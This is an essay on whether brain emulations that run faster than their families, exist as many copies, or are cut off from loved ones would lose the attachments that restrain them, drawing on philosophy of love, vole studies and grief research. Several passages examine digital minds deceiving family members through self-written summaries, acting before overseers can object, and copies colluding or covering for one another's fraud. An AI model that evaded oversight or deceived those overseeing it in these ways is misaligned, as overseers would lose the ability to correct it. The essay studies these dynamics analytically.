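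An emulation that runs faster than its family has more time for friendship, but it can't spend the extra time with them. The engineer could spend it with colleagues who run at his speed, and his bonds with them might compete with his love for his daughter. He could also spend the 19 years working alone on one bridge after another. If attachments weaken mainly because new ones replace them, he might come to dinner hardly changed, although so much solitude could harm him in other ways.

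Missed contact and replacement most likely work together to weaken ties, and a high k brings plenty of both. At k = 8, evidence from students and migrants is a reasonable guide, and it suggests that friendships would suffer but most family ties would last. At k = 1,000 there is no good human comparison, because people who go decades between meetings have usually lost contact or chosen to end it.

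### A father who ages faster than his daughter

Speed also makes the two of them age at different rates. After one calendar year at k = 1,000, with five hours of visits a week, the engineer has lived about 970 years since the scan. He has spent eleven days of that time with his daughter, who is now nine. AI Impacts writes that some emulations would have "whole lifetimes while others are getting started on a single thought".

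He passes the subjective age of 120 about a month after the scan. Human lives provide no evidence about attachment beyond that age. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that emulations can no longer compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. At k = 1,000, three subjective centuries take less than four months. In 1994 Hanson also said that emulations might eventually go mad in some unknown way.

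One of Hanson's predictions counts against the worry. He expects subjectively older emulations to have stronger attachments, lie less and commit fewer crimes, as older people tend to. The trend may well continue to a subjective age of 80 or 90. But older people mostly have partners and friends who have aged alongside them, while an emulation's stronger attachments could be to its colleagues. If its mind then became inflexible, it would keep the attachments it had at that point, which may no longer include one to the daughter.

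The engineer's daughter sees him at dinner every Sunday and expects him to remember that she fell out with her best friend last week, but for him 19 years have passed since he heard about the quarrel. Hanson expects emulations to keep audio-visual recordings of their lives, so the engineer could watch the previous dinner before he arrives. This might help more than it seems. *Ties that last* (2013), a study of research collaborations, found that partners stay together when they reflect on the quality of their relationship and what they have been through together. Research collaboration is very different from fatherhood, but people do use photographs to keep love alive.

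The engineer also has one advantage over an ordinary father who comes home after 19 years to a grown woman he doesn't know. His own daughter is still eight and only a week older, so what he knows about her is still true.

He would find it harder to keep up the relationship than to keep his knowledge of her. The relationship depends partly on each recognising the other, and she knows him as the man of 40 who left a few months ago. He would have to explain centuries of his life to a child in a few hours, or leave most of it out. If he leaves it out and behaves convincingly as he used to, she may not notice that he has stopped feeling much. The family is well placed to detect a badly made emulation, but a good one that had drifted slowly could deceive them for longer, because it would have had years to practise.

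Hanson suggests that some emulated couples might run at different speeds, which implies that he doesn't think unequal ageing must end love. But either partner in such a couple can change speed, and they can take turns waiting.

### Objections that come too late

The engineer might love his daughter as much as ever and still lose the restraint that comes from having to answer to his family. The pension manager's husband read the bank statements every month. If she were an emulation at k = 1,000, she would live 83 years between statements. If she made one decision each working day that he might object to, she would make about 4,800 of them between one Sunday dinner and the next.

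He would first have to notice. She does 19 years of work in a week, and he has a few evenings to go through it, so he would depend on summaries that she writes herself. She would also find him much easier to read than he finds her. Overcoming Bias predicts that when two speeds meet, the slower party is more transparent. If she kept running fast while they talked, she would have 83 minutes to prepare an answer when he paused for five seconds.

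She would also worry less in advance about his objection. Hanson noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem lower to a fast emulation, which would make investing in the future less attractive. Keeping a good name with one's family is a similar investment. A row next Sunday is 19 years away for her, and people rarely give up something they want today to avoid a row they expect in 19 years. He could still threaten to leave, but she already spends almost none of her life with him. The threat would work only if those few hours mattered to her far out of proportion to their number.

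The delay matters less when the harm is slow. Her clients, their banks and the courts still work at ordinary speed, so if a large transfer takes a day to clear, her husband still has that day to stop it. But she won't have waited for him. By the time he objects to her first decision, she may have made thousands more that depend on it, and reversing the first would mean reversing them all.

He could not act in time to stop harm that happens entirely among fast emulations. If she bullied a subordinate who ran at her speed for ten subjective years, the bullying would be over in less than four calendar days. Only someone else running at that speed, such as a colleague, could intervene. Of the things a speed-up threatens, it most clearly damages the family's ability to object, because that loss follows from the difference in speed even if nobody's feelings change.

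### Slowing down, and wanting to

Nobody has to live this way, because an emulation can pause. At k = 1,000, the engineer could live through 163 hours of work, sleep and leisure in just under ten minutes of calendar time, and then pause until Sunday. He would have an ordinary week between dinners, and time with her would again take up 3 per cent of his life. The number of hours he lives between visits is what separates him from her, and fast hardware allows that number to be large but doesn't require it.

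Pausing would also save computation, because a paused emulation needs only storage. It takes nothing from his lifespan if subjective time is what wears him out. But his colleagues would keep working, and a team running at k = 1,000 lives through seven months during a single five-hour dinner at normal speed. He would return to find the project finished or his job taken. If he paused for most of every week, he would get no more done than an ordinary engineer, and an employer who pays for speed would have little reason to keep him.

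Hanson expects competition to push wages close to the cost of an emulation's hardware, so most emulations could rarely afford to turn down work. An emulation with savings, or with a job that involves talking to ordinary humans, would be freer to choose.

On his first day the engineer would want to pause, because he loves his daughter exactly as much as his original did. If he stops after each subjective week, he never goes longer without contact with her than an ordinary working father does, and he will probably want to stop again the next week. But if he decides to finish a design first and reconsider pausing in one calendar day, he will by then have lived 2.7 years without her, and those years will have shaped the man who decides. A short calendar delay can therefore do a lot of damage to his attachment, and each delay may make the next one easier.

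He could instead treat the fast period as a spell of work abroad. Hanson thinks retirement at slow speeds would be very cheap. The engineer could work for 300 subjective years, which would take about one summer, and then retire to normal speed and watch his daughter grow up. She would have missed him for a few months. Many migrant workers make a similar bargain, and many do go home, but none of them has stayed away for 300 years. (He might also leave a copy at home at normal speed, though the one who stayed close to her would then be the copy.)

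Duty could also bring him back, and it might outlast his love. He may have promised to visit, or think that a father owes his child his presence whatever he feels. Visiting out of duty might even restore some of the love, as getting back in touch sometimes does between old friends. But duty gives him a reason to slow down only if he still believes he is bound by it when he no longer misses her, and his employer would have had centuries of his subjective time to argue that he isn't.

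## Copies of one person and the people that person loves

If the engineer left a copy of himself at home while he worked at high speed, his daughter would have a father at breakfast every day, but two men would now love her exactly as much as he did when he agreed to the copying. Copying duplicates a person's feelings but not the people he loves, who usually have only one place in their lives for him. It can therefore strain an attachment in the first minute, even if every copy runs at ordinary speed, whereas a speed-up takes time to do so.

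### Who keeps the family

In Hanson's 1994 essay, a contract lawyer who is already an emulation gets an offer from someone to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her husband, and the copy would start from scratch. She decides by asking whether the copy would find its life worth living, which depends mostly on its wages. If they are high enough, she might agree even though the copy would begin in debt for its own hardware. She doesn't consider what it would be like for the copy to remember a marriage it has no part in.

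Many people would probably also leave the family with the original. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a scan that creates a digital Dave and leaves the biological Dave alive. He thinks it natural to say that the biological one is Dave, and so has rights to Dave's possessions and friends that the digital one lacks. Favoring the original doesn't settle the question if the scan destroys the original, or if operators start two copies from the same file. Neither copy would then have the original body, so someone would have to choose between them or draw lots.

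Karnofsky, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, describes what it might be like to find out that you are the copy. A digital person with a deadline orders a temporary copy to write half of a report, goes to bed, and wakes up in a hotel room as the copy. "I didn't want to BE the copy!" it protests. The other version says it can do the work and stop existing that night, do the work and retire to a slower community, or stay on at normal speed as a sort of identical twin, with "potentially sticky situations" over relationships and jobs. The copy admits that it had always pictured itself as the permanent one.

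The sketch is fiction, but the mistake seems easy to make. Every copy remembers agreeing to the copying and expecting to go home afterwards. If a family takes back only one of a hundred copies, the other ninety-nine were wrong to expect that. Besides any grief, they may feel cheated by the copy who went home to their husband.

A spouse could try to stay with every copy. *Love and Fission* (Blumson and Joaquin, 2024) discusses the television series *Living with Yourself*, in which a therapy creates a clone of a man named Miles, and both versions come home to his wife, Kate. On a traditional view, love is constant, so Kate must go on loving Miles, and exclusive, so she may love only one man. If both men are continuations of Miles, she cannot meet both demands. Blumson and Joaquin conclude that if one person can become two, constancy and exclusivity cannot both be essential to love. If both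 are duties, Kate faces a genuine moral dilemma. Blumson and Joaquin find exclusivity more doubtful than constancy.

The argument does not settle whether Kate would want two husbands. Nobody, however, thinks a child is disloyal for loving two parents, though a child has limited time to spend with the copies of a parent.

### Whether a copy was there

A copy's claim on the family depends partly on whether it took part in the family's past. A copy remembers the original person's wedding, but it may have started running years afterward.

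Parfit imagined an operation in which surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. It would be arbitrary to say that he is one of them and not the other. It would also be odd to say that he has died, because he would have survived if only one of the transplants had worked. Parfit concludes that the man has what matters in survival even though he is not identical to either person. The course notes *What Matters in Survival* define the relation that matters, which Parfit calls R, as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Unlike identity, R can hold between one person and several later people. If Parfit is right, all of an emulation's copies are related to the original's past in the way that matters, and it is much less important which of them, if any, is the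 same person who got married.

Blumson and Joaquin describe three rival views, which disagree about whether the copies ever got married. On the first, several people can occupy the same body, so a hundred women shared the bride's body at the wedding and each copy really did get married. On the second, a person does not survive if more than one later person continues her mental life. A single emulation might then be the wife, but none of a hundred copies would be. On the third, a person survives as whoever has the best claim to be her, and as nobody if there is a tie. Any view that rules out branching makes a copy's marriage depend on whether a technician in another building starts a second copy. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts in this way.

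In *The Duplication of Love's Reasons*, Milligan is sympathetic to the view that love requires an actual shared history. On that view, a duplicate has only "quasi-memories", which imitate remembering. His main example is Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an alien ocean produces a duplicate of a man's dead wife. The duplicate may be as gentle and funny as the wife was, and those are reasons to love her too. But only the wife was there when he was weak, and she came to love him through her own agency. The duplicate inherited her love for him from a past that is not her own. He may have new reasons to love the duplicate, such as her peculiar vulnerability, but loving her for those reasons would be a new love.

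Milligan does not claim to have shown that love's reasons cannot be fully duplicated. The ocean is also a poor model for emulation, because how it gives the duplicate her memories is unknown, whereas a copy's memories come from the wife's own brain through a process designed to preserve them. If a copy remembers sitting up all night with a feverish son, she remembers it because the wife was there and the copy was made from her brain. Whether the copy shares that history or only remembers it may partly depend on how we define "sharing". The family will still decide whether to accept her, and their decision will matter to her.

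Even Parfit's claims about love do not cover a hundred copies of one person existing at once. He imagines falling in love with Mary Smith in a community where a machine replaces everyone over 30 with a new replica each year, and says he both would and ought to love her replica. Milligan points out that this holds only if there is one Mary Smith at a time, since our limited capacity for love might not extend to several.

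### What a copy's love responds to

Philosophers who write about duplicates mostly ask whether a lover should accept one in place of the person he lost. But the love that would restrain a copy is its own love for the family it remembers. If a mother is copied and her son is not, the question is what her love for him responds to, and whether her copy still has it.

Kolodny argues in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that the reason for love is the relationship itself. Protasi, in *Loving People For Who They Are*, quotes his definition of a friendship or romance as an "ongoing pattern of concern". A copy whose family shuts her out has little of that left. Even if she counts as having shared the past, she is now concerned for them but they are not concerned for her.

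Protasi objects that Kolodny puts the relationship before the love, when people enter loving relationships because they love each other. She argues that someone can also have good reasons to love a person who doesn't love them back. In her example, Luvell secretly loves his married best friend, Belo, feels sad when Belo is sad, and tries to help when Belo is struggling. Luvell's love doesn't look like a mistake, though Kolodny calls unrequited love "futile pining". Protasi writes only about romantic love, and Luvell has the advantage of seeing Belo often. Still, his case suggests that concern for a particular person can be reasonable without a loving relationship to support it, and a copy who can't go home is in roughly that position.

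Protasi lists several philosophers, including Keller (2000) in *How Do I Love Thee?*, who hold that people love others for their qualities. On this view, every copy of a mother has all the reasons she had to love her son, because he is as funny and stubborn the day after the copying as he was the day before. The standard objections are that a mother could then accept a substitute with the same qualities, should exchange her son for a child with better ones, and might have no reason to love him once he changed. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* observes that someone who loses a book can usually replace it with another copy and be no worse off, but a grieving lover cannot simply replace the person they lost.

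A copy could face this objection in practice. She might see her son for a few minutes a week and a similar boy next door every day, and the theory would give her little reason to prefer her son. Its defenders can reply that some of the qualities worth loving took shape in the relationship, such as the way he laughs at her jokes. But that reply makes shared history important again, and it is disputed whether a copy has one with her son.

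Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, holds that love responds to the worth someone has simply as a person. Respect for that worth stops people from treating him merely as a means to their ends, and love also disarms their emotional defences against him. Everyone has this worth, and appreciating it in one person does not involve comparing him with others. Copying a mother does not change her son's worth, so her copy's love for him is as well founded as hers.

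This doesn't seem to explain why she loves him and not the boy next door, who is worth just as much. Velleman replies that people can see this worth only through someone's looks and behaviour, can see it better in some people than in others, and have limited attention. But seeing it requires contact, and a copy may have little. Velleman also separates loving someone from putting him first. He says a man should save his wife before strangers because of the couple's mutual commitments and shared history, reasons that "have nothing essentially to do with love".

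Velleman's view implies that a copy who lost her place in the family could keep her love for her son but lose some of her grounds for favouring him. That might make her less dangerous, since favouritism is what tempts a mother to steal for her child. Velleman says his sympathy for his own children's difficulties at school extends naturally to their classmates. If love generally worked like that, it would protect strangers better than the research on crime and corruption suggests. But he is reporting his own experience, and some devoted parents do cheat other people's children.

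Bagley argues in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy* that theories that base love on the loved person's qualities give the wrong kind of reason for it, that each of the other theories explains only part of what it should, and that there are several kinds of love. A copy may well have lost the basis for some of these kinds and kept the basis for others. None of these theories predicts what the copy will feel. A woman who became convinced that she had no reason to love her son would still love him that evening. Over the years, though, such a theory could give her an argument for giving up her attachment to him.

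### A hundred mothers and one son

Suppose the scan kills the pension manager, and her employer starts 100 copies of her on the same morning. Each copy runs at ordinary speed and looks after the savings of ten thousand people. Her son is ten and has 20 free hours a week. If the copies share that time equally, each gets 12 minutes a week with him.

That is 0.12 per cent of a copy's life, about the share the engineer would have if he ran 26 times faster than his daughter and saw her for five hours a week. The copies can't give the son more than 20 free hours a week by changing themselves, but they could take turns, so that each had all his free time for one week in every hundred, or once in nearly two years. If they also paused between turns, as the engineer could between dinners, each copy would seem to see her son every week, but he would be 18 after about four of those weeks.

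He and his father might prefer to settle on one copy, and the other 99 might each get a Christmas card. Hanson lists whom to send Christmas cards to among the questions social custom would have to answer. But suppose they try the equal split, and consider copy 57.

Each copy of the manager can bond as well as the original could, and she has nearly the whole week to form bonds with other people. She also starts with the original's full concern for her son, because copying a person doesn't divide her feelings. The son now has a hundred people who would do almost anything for him, which could include stealing. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of stealing in a given year, the chance that at least one would steal that year would be about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single manager.

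The relationship is harder to sustain. Copy 57 can watch recordings of all 20 hours, so she may know that he has quarrelled with a friend or learned to dive. He can't follow her life in the same way. In 12 minutes he has to remember which of a hundred nearly identical women she is and what she told him last week, and after a year he has heard almost nothing about what each of them has done. He might treat them all as one mother with a bad memory, or he might grow close to a few and be polite to the rest, but he would hardly know copy 57 as a separate person unless she was one of those few.

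Her family is also less able to hold her accountable. Her husband used to read one set of bank statements, and now he has a hundred to read in the same amount of time. He may also find it harder to tell when she is lying, since Hanson expects emulations to have more conscious control over their faces, which could hide the unconscious signs of a lie. If he does catch her, he can only threaten to take away her 12 minutes a week, and he can't do that if he has already chosen another copy as his wife.

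He could threaten to cut off all hundred for what one of them did. Hanson raises a similar question about which copies the law should punish for one copy's crime. Punishing all of them would be unjust to the other 99, but it would give them a strong reason to watch her.

### Ninety-nine others to look after him

Before she was copied, the pension manager held back partly because her son would grow up without her while she was in prison. Copy 57 can tell herself that if she goes to prison, he will still have 99 other copies of his mother.

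In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a faulty scanner that leaves a man with only days to live, while a replica of him wakes up healthy on Mars. The replica appears on a screen and promises to take up the man's life where he leaves off. He loves the man's wife and will care for the children with her. The man admits that this consoles him a little. Parfit argues that the man has much less to regret than he thinks, because being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

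The replica continues the man as he was that morning, before the scan, so it lacks his last few hours. Parfit calls this "slightly inconvenient" in a passage that *Persons in Prospect* quotes. A year after the copying, the loss would be larger, because nobody else has lived copy 57's year. But her son played very little part in that year, so for him she is still easy to replace.

*Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, by Parfit's own definitions, relation R also holds across the branches. Copy 57 would then survive, in the sense that matters, as copy 58. The paper presents this as a fault in Parfit's account, but a copy who accepted the conclusion would have even less reason to be careful.

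How much restraint she loses depends on what she fears for her son. If she fears that he will have nobody to look after him, one other copy removes most of the danger. If each copy has an independent 10 per cent chance of going to prison, the chance that he is left alone is 10 per cent with one mother, 1 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with three. Extra copies don't reduce the disgrace in this way. He could still find out about the theft, and it might be harder to bear, because he would wonder about the 99 other women who started out with the thief's character. Copy 57 also keeps her selfish reasons for caution, since she is the one who would go to prison.

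Her reasoning also has a weakness, because the other copies are so like her that they may all think of the same excuse. If all hundred separately took a 10 per cent risk of prison, about ten would go to prison and the boy would have about ninety mothers left. But if they all joined the same fraud, a single investigation could send them all to prison. She can rely on the others only to the extent that their decisions and risks are independent of hers.

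Having less to lose doesn't always make people behave worse. A copy who knows that 99 others are at home to care for her son might take a dangerous rescue job that her original would have refused for his sake. In Karnofsky's sketch, the other version tries to persuade the temporary copy to do its work and then cease to exist. It tells the copy that people it cares about are counting on it, and that their lives together will go on. Love for the family is then a reason for the copy to accept its own end. Knowing that others will look after her son removes one of copy 57's reasons for caution, and what she does then depends on what else she wants.

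### Leaving it to the others

A copy who still loves her son may also stop feeling that looking after him is her job in particular. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the classic experiment is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) by John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, then heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure but was in fact a recording. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four others were. Many of those who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset, so they had not simply stopped caring.

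Later research has qualified this result. *The Bystander-Effect* (Peter Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined studies with more than 7,000 participants and confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found the effect weaker in dangerous emergencies. *Would I Be Helped?* (Richard Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were there.

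The findings are compatible, because each person's chance of helping can fall without lowering the chance that somebody helps. If five people each had a 31 per cent chance of helping and acted independently, the chance that at least one of them helped would be 84 per cent, almost the same as for one student who thought he was alone. Similarly, the boy could be well cared for while copy 57 does hardly anything for him, but she would have lost the habit of arranging her life around him.

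The bystander studies are only loosely comparable to the case of a mother's copies. Most of the people in these studies were strangers to the victim and had seconds or minutes to act, and Darley and Latané's students could not see what the others were doing. The copies love the boy and have years to draw up a rota. A rota would cover his meals and homework well enough, but it would be less likely to cover asking copy 57 how she paid for her new house. That question is awkward to ask, and her husband and the 99 other copies might each assume that someone else had asked it.

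### Copies who watch one another

The other copies might also be better watchers than her husband was. They do the same job, so they would recognise a suspicious transfer that he would take for routine. They know how she talks herself into things, because they did it the same way before the copying. They also have a stake in her conduct. Hanson suggests that a large number of standardised workers might have an advantage in building a reputation in trades such as contract law. A client would have reason to trust or distrust all the copies based on how one of them behaved, so if copy 57 robbed a client, the others could lose that client's trust too.

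The other copies could also shame Copy 57 for stealing the money. A thief can usually tell herself that anyone in her place would have done the same. Copy 57 would have to say this to 99 women who started with her character, memories and love for the boy, had the same opportunity and did not steal. If thirty of them had also stolen, she would have better evidence for that excuse than a human thief usually has.

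The copies' similarity can make them worse at watching one another. An argument that persuaded copy 57 that the theft was harmless might well persuade copy 58. The copies might also share the proceeds, and in the dice experiment by Weisel and Shalvi, players who profited from a partner's lies went along with them. Copies who were very loyal to one another might cover for her even if they got nothing. So the other 99 would probably restrain her best when her theft would harm them too, for example by ruining the name they all work under. If the theft benefited all the copies and harmed only the clients, an auditor who was not a copy would be more likely to object.

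## Being cut off from loved ones

Copy 57 still had 12 minutes a week with her son. Another emulation might have no contact with its family at all, and what it loses depends on the reason. A mother whose son has died is in a different position from one who can't reach him, or one whose son refuses to speak to her.

### Four kinds of separation

Suppose the pension manager has a single emulation, running at ordinary speed. Her husband and son might be dead, for example because a company stored her scan for seventy years before first running it. Their deaths end the relationships, and nobody in her family can object to what she does. She may love her son as much as ever, but that love no longer gives her most of the reasons it once did for or against the fraud, since stolen money can't pay for his degree and prison can't take her away from him.

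Her family might instead be alive but out of reach. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who obtained one copy of an emulation might secretly force millions of others like it to work for them. A stolen copy of the manager would know that her son was growing up somewhere and could still come to harm, so she would have as much reason to worry about him as before. But she would have lost the contact that keeps up a relationship, and her husband couldn't object to anything she did. If she expected to escape one day, she might still act as if she would have to explain herself to him.

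Her husband might also be reachable but reject her, because he believes that his wife died in the scanner and that the emulation is only a program with her memories. His refusal would end the relationship. He could still notice a fraud and report it to the police, but the fear of losing him would no longer deter her from committing one. She may still care about him, or she may come to resent him.

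Lastly, her employer might give her simulations of her husband and son, programs that look and talk as they did. If she doesn't know about the substitution, she still cares about her real son, but everything she hears about him is invented. The relationship is an imitation, and the employer decides what the simulated husband objects to. A simulated husband who praised every profitable trade could be worse than none, because she would take his approval as a sign that she was behaving well. (Simulations detailed enough to have minds would be new people, whom she might come to love in their own right.)

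None of these situations immediately removes her capacity to bond or her concern for her family. Whether they fade later depends partly on how attachment works in the brain.

### How a bond fades in voles

The most detailed experiments on separation use prairie voles, small North American rodents that live in lasting pairs. Sadino, Bradeen and colleagues (2023), in *Prolonged partner separation erodes nucleus accumbens transcriptional signatures of pair bonding*, housed males with females for two weeks. They then either left the pairs together or separated them, for 48 hours or for four weeks. To test each male, they tethered his partner and an unfamiliar vole at opposite ends of a cage and recorded for three hours which one he huddled with. Males still preferred their partners after both 48 hours and four weeks apart. But separation stopped the bond from growing stronger. Males that stayed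 with their partners huddled with them more as the weeks went by, and separated males did not.

In other males, the researchers measured gene activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward and motivation. Males living with a mate have a different pattern there from males living with a brother. The difference was fairly stable while pairs stayed together, with a correlation of 0.38 between two weeks of pairing and six. After 48 hours apart, the correlation with the bonded pattern was still 0.32. After four weeks apart, it was only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

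The behaviour had therefore hardly changed, even though the brain had changed a great deal. The same laboratory had earlier found that males could form a new bond after four weeks apart but not after two. Sadino and colleagues suggest that the fading pattern prepares a male for a new partner, while his lasting preference would let him resume the old bond if his partner came back. Another group had found that the preference disappeared after four weeks, but its voles had spent much less time together before the separation, and a more established bond may take longer to fade.

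The same laboratory also examined how rewarding voles found their partner after separation. Pierce, Protter and colleagues (2024), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects the selective nature of pair bonds*, trained eleven voles to press one lever to reach their partner and another to reach a stranger. A sensor in the brain recorded the release of dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in motivation. At first, the voles released more dopamine when pressing for their partner or huddling with it than when doing the same with a stranger. After four weeks apart, this difference had disappeared, although they still huddled with the partner more often. Pierce and colleagues think this suggests "a devaluation of the bond rather than simply forgetting". They add that further experiments are needed to check how much of the decline would have happened over time anyway.

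Soon after a separation, voles respond in almost the opposite way. *Acute partner loss enhances social motivation and nucleus accumbens dopamine release* (Komatsu, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that voles recently parted from a mate or a same-sex companion sought company more and released more dopamine. A separated vole seems to go through a period of strong longing before its partner loses some of its special appeal.

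If people responded as voles do, an emulation cut off from her husband would long for him at first. Later, she would still recognise him and prefer his company, but he would no longer move her as he used to. That later state is close to what people who worry about attachments expect. However, nobody knows whether a human marriage would reach it, or how long that would take. Unlike voles, people can reread a partner's letters and promise to wait for each other, which might help sustain the attachment.

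*On the nature of grief* (Dashti and Goncalves, 2026) reviews similar evidence from other animals. Budgerigars resumed their pair bonds after up to 70 days apart. After spending equal time with each of two successive mates, they preferred the more recent one, so a new bond may weaken an old one more than time does. The review also describes one long-term effect on the capacity to bond. Pigtail macaques that researchers had separated at six months old had smaller social networks at four years old. Because they were separated as infants, the finding is little evidence about an adult who already knows how to make friends.

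Attachment in voles also seems to depend less on any single chemical than researchers once thought. Drug experiments had suggested that voles could not bond unless their brains responded to the hormone oxytocin. *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023) describes three lines of voles gene-edited to lack the oxytocin receptor. They still preferred their mates to strangers and raised their young.

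The receptor still matters. According to *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, females without it were at first less sociable towards unfamiliar males, while males without it showed more interest in unfamiliar females. The edited voles had lacked the receptor from conception, so their brains may have developed other ways to form bonds. An adult who suddenly lost the same chemistry might do worse, and the drug experiments are probably a better guide to that case.

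### What bereaved people feel

Most people who lose someone they love grieve but are not permanently overwhelmed. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes prolonged grief disorder, in which people continue to long for the dead person, or remain preoccupied with them, with intense emotional pain. For a diagnosis, the grief must last at least six months, go well beyond what the person's culture expects, and interfere with daily life.

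*The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies. Estimates based on the standard criteria ranged from 1.5 to 15.3 per cent of bereaved adults, with a median of 6.9 per cent. Studies of bereaved parents had a median of 29 per cent. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* cites an earlier analysis of 14 studies, with 8,035 bereaved adults, which put the rate at 9.8 per cent. The studies used different questionnaires and often changed the criteria, which probably explains some of the variation. The disorder becomes rarer with time. In one group of people who had cared for a dying relative, the rate fell from 7.3 per cent after six months to 1.9 per cent after three years.

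These figures suggest that the manager's emulation would probably recover from one death in the family, although her risk would be much higher if her son had died. If she woke after seventy years, she would lose everyone at once, and nobody around her would remember them or grieve with her. That would make her more like the sole survivor of a disaster than an ordinary widow. Speed could also separate her from other mourners. At k = 1,000, six months of grief would take less than five hours of calendar time, so the worst of her grief might pass before anyone had arranged the funeral.

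A stolen copy who didn't know whether her family was alive might never recover. The American therapist Pauline Boss called this ambiguous loss, after working with the wives of pilots missing in the Vietnam War. Boss argued that people in this position often can't finish grieving, because that would mean giving up on someone who might come home. The copy might therefore keep her attachment for longer than a widow would, while remaining distressed.

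People can recover from grief and still care about the person who died. Many researchers now think that mourners can keep a continuing bond, an inner relationship with the dead person that still affects how they think and act. Early theorists often described grieving as a series of stages towards letting go, and *That Is What We Have Left of Her*, a study of Norwegian parents who had lost a baby, describes the dispute that followed.

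A continuing bond can be painful as well as helpful. Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues (2022), in *Still With Me?*, surveyed 364 bereaved people in Germany. Those who drew more comfort and security from the dead person tended to report more personal growth, but also more severe grief. The survey couldn't show whether the bond caused either, but it suggests an emulation might keep her love for many years and still suffer because of it.

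### Whether loss makes people selfish

A bereaved person might also care less about everyone else. Dashti and Goncalves describe 22 wild baboons that had lost a close female relative or a child. Their stress hormones rose for about a month, and they sought new company, roughly doubling their average number of grooming partners from 1.9 to 3.8. But in a later analysis, baboons that had been loners before the loss ended up with fewer partners than baboons that had lost nobody. Bereaved bonnet macaque mothers in India became more isolated and more aggressive. Loss can therefore lead an animal towards others or away from them, depending partly on its character and on how others treat it.

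*Psychiatric Morbidity, Violent Crime, and Suicide among Children and Adolescents Exposed to Parental Death* (Holly Wilcox and colleagues, 2010) used Swedish national records on about half a million people who had lost a parent while young. These people were more likely than those with living parents to have a conviction for a violent crime, whatever the parent had died of. This fits the idea that losing a parent removes a restraint, but a death may also leave a family poorer, and parents who die young often had other problems that affected their children. Most of the bereaved had no such conviction. An adult emulation would also have grown up with her parents' guidance, which many of these children lost while they still needed it.

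Rejection may have a different effect from bereavement. In *If You Can't Join Them, Beat Them* (2001), Jean Twenge and colleagues told some students that nobody in their group had chosen to work with them. In a later game, those students gave an opponent who had insulted them louder and longer blasts of noise than did students who were told they had been chosen. In *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* (2007), Jon Maner and colleagues found that excluded students often became more interested in making new friends, though not with the people who had just rejected them.

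The manager's emulation might respond either way to her husband's refusal. The students lost the good opinion of strangers for half an hour, so the experiments can't show what losing a marriage would do to her. They do suggest that she would be more likely to become hostile to him if he turned her away than if he died.

### People cut off from almost everyone

A prisoner in solitary confinement loses nearly all company, not just his family's. The psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 randomly chosen prisoners in a California isolation unit and reported the results in *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003). Of the prisoners, 88 per cent described irrational anger, 83 per cent social withdrawal, 73 per cent emotional flatness, 61 per cent violent fantasies and 41 per cent hallucinations.

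The prison had isolated many of these men because it considered them dangerous, so some would probably have been angry and withdrawn anyway. *A Longitudinal Study of Administrative Segregation* (Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2013) followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found no general decline among those in isolation. Critics, including Haney, replied that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, and that prisoners may hide distress on a questionnaire. Isolation probably harms many people badly, but how many is still uncertain.

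Numbness and anger would be more dangerous in an emulation than in the prisoners, who can't act on much of what they feel because they are locked in cells. A numb and angry emulation might still have access to, for example, ten thousand pension accounts.

People who spend the winter at a polar station are cut off from home too, but they have company and useful work. In *Psychological Effects of Polar Expeditions* (2008), Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld report disturbed sleep, low mood, poor concentration and quarrels among expedition members. About 5 per cent meet the criteria for a psychiatric disorder, while others come home more confident and self-reliant. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Gro Sandal and colleagues, 2018) reports that crews at the Concordia station used most coping strategies less around midwinter. The researchers compared this to hibernation, since withdrawing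 mentally may save effort until conditions improve.

In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days confined to a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues (2014) found that two of them showed hardly any signs of distress, while one reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks. The crew also reported about five times as many conflicts with mission control as with one another.

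That last finding is relevant to accountability, because the men seem to have found supervision by people who didn't share their life harder to put up with than each other's company. An emulation cut off from home might likewise side with the people around it and resent outsiders who question its work. But the sample was only six men, and some of the conflicts may have been about real mistakes by mission control.

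Polar crews look more resilient than a random person would be, because they volunteer, pass psychological tests and know when they will go home, and most can still write to their families. They could be a fair guide to some emulations, since an employer might also choose a calm person to scan, but they are a poor guide to a stolen copy with no return date. The researchers mostly measured mood, sleep and conflict, so their results can't settle whether anyone came to love their family less, though they give no sign that a winter away makes ordinary people ruthless.

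### Guidance from people who are gone

Someone who can no longer reach a loved one may still act as that person would have wished. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines a man who promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man thinks the money would do more good at a hospital, and no one else knows about the promise. Smart, a utilitarian, sees no good reason not to give it to the hospital, but many people would feel bound by the promise. If the manager's emulation had promised her dying husband never to steal from clients, she could feel bound in the same way, even seventy years after his death.

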